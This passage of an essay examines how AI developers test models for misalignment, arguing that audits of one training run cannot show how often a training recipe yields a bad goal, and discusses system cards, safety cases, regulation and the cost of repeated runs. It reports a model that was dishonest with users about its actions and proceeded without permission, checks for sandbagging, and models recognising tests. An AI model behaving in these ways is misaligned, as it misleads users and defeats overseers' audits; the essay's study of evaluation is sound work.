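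The number of failed attempts is also useful evidence, and a developer who reports only the final pass leaves it out. Suppose three models fail before the fourth passes. That sequence is about 170 times more likely if half of all seeds lead to the bad goal than if 2% do.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). Astra was more often dishonest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs, and will presumably change the training as well as the seed. If the changes remove the cause of the problem, fewer runs will go wrong. If they mainly teach the model to do well on the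 tests that Astra failed, the catch rate could fall. In the example, lowering the catch rate from 80% to 20% raises the chance that a passing model is bad from 0.43% to 1.7%. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained against disclosure show that training can lower the catch rate, at least when researchers do this deliberately.

### What developers test now

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model and its test results. The cards mostly report model audits. Developers often test several checkpoints, but these come from different points in one model's development, not from repeated runs of its recipe.

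Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 from various stages of training as well as the final release candidate. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes the system card's section on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a version without safety training. Another Claude model graded them, researchers checked the suspicious ones by hand, and they found no explicit sandbagging. Checks like this could catch a problem that appears or disappears during training, but they can't show whether a second training run would have had it.

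Developers also have to decide how far test results from one checkpoint apply to a later one. The *Scope of testing* section of OpenAI's o1 system card lists two checkpoints, a nearly final one and the December 2024 release. OpenAI judged that its earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later changes were small improvements, such as better instruction following. That is reasonable if the behaviour was already settled, but less safe if a little extra training can shift it. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein found that short fine-tuning on insecure code made some models less truthful.

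A model's name may not identify the weights that a company tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the scores published at a launch describe the version tested then, while the scores given for older models may come from later versions. Less than three weeks after publication, OpenAI added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and replaced some of its alignment tests. A week later it added another appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots raise a separate problem for a model audit, because even if Astra's goals are unchanged, an agent that never switches off could meet situations that the original tests didn't cover.

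Some system cards use one model's results as evidence about another. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 directly. Seed sensitivity weakens the comparison more than it weakens the tests, because two models with similar capabilities and scores can still have learned different goals. This is less of a problem when comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic covers in one card because they are the same model with different safeguards.

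A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity could largely be used to tell tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour has been modest so far. If that effect grew, the same passing score would be less informative.

Ordinary use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw kinds of failure that none of the existing pre-release tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. It's not clear whether another run of the same recipe would have failed in the same ways, but the case shows that an audit can miss nearly all unfamiliar problems.

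### Safety cases for a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. Anthropic has sketched possible safety cases for AI, and writes that their conclusion should ideally be a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system.

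In principle, a safety case can cover the training process as well as the finished model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as part of development.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

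The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up training data that rewards cheating, isolate the model from outside systems, and monitor it while it trains. They should also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and set thresholds past which the run must stop.

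Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) describes how approval of a training run would work. After the team responsible for the run writes its safety case, someone outside the team looks for flaws in it, writes a dissent and separately estimates the risk. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the company has to be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

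These controls are meant to make a particular run less dangerous while it happens, but they don't certify the recipe. A certificate would need an estimate of how often the recipe produces a bad goal, and the measures that The Indian Express and Bu list don't include one. Two items could help to provide that estimate. Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines includes analysis of earlier runs, which would be more useful if developers kept comparable records of what each model went on to pursue. Bu also says researchers should investigate serious incidents with experiments that remove parts of the training or resample it. If that includes repeating a stage of training with new seeds, it would help to distinguish a bad recipe from an unlucky run.

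Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Among other things, he worries about relying on a list of known risks, and a list of conflict tests has the same weakness.

OpenAI applies a similar approach after training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. Each review evaluates both the model and its safeguards. These reviews add more audits of a single training run.

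### What the rules cover

Existing law mostly treats the model as the thing to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit a California law on transparency in frontier AI and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Its process applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use, where a model might get around human oversight.

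The EU AI Act has elements of both approaches. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and document their training methods. Neither duty requires them to train a model more than once, and even a detailed description of a recipe doesn't show how often it produces a faulty model.

### Can anyone afford to certify a recipe?

The main objection to certifying a recipe is the cost of the training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider experiments like theirs infeasible on frontier models. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs go wrong, a developer would need about 300 runs with no bad ones. If the audit catches only 80% of bad models, the number of runs needed rises to about 375, even with no false alarms.

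One option is to run smaller pilots, which cost much less. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards across all stages of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would wait while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training and tests. But Schreiber and Goldstein's larger models tended to become more misaligned than their smaller ones, so a small pilot could underestimate misalignment in the full-scale run.

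Another option is to repeat only the later stages of training, starting from one base model. This misses any variation that comes from the pretraining seed, which mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in Yang and Park's experiments. That may not matter to a company that has already pretrained its base model, because it will only deploy models built on that base and needs to know how often further training from it goes wrong. This narrower certificate would take much less compute to produce, but it wouldn't apply to the next base model.

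Developers could also skip the certificate and test every release thoroughly. This avoids extra training runs, and only this approach examines the weights people will use. But without an estimate of how often the recipe fails, developers can't work out how likely a model that passes is to be faulty.

A few repeated runs could still rule out the worst recipes. Suppose a developer trains ten models from one base, changing only the seed, and audits each one as in the worked example. If half of all seeds led to the bad goal, three or more of the ten models would fail about 87% of the time. If only 2% of seeds did, three or more models would fail about 2% of the time, mostly because of false alarms. Ten runs would usually expose a recipe that produces the bad goal half the time, but couldn't distinguish one that produces it in 2% of runs from one that never does.
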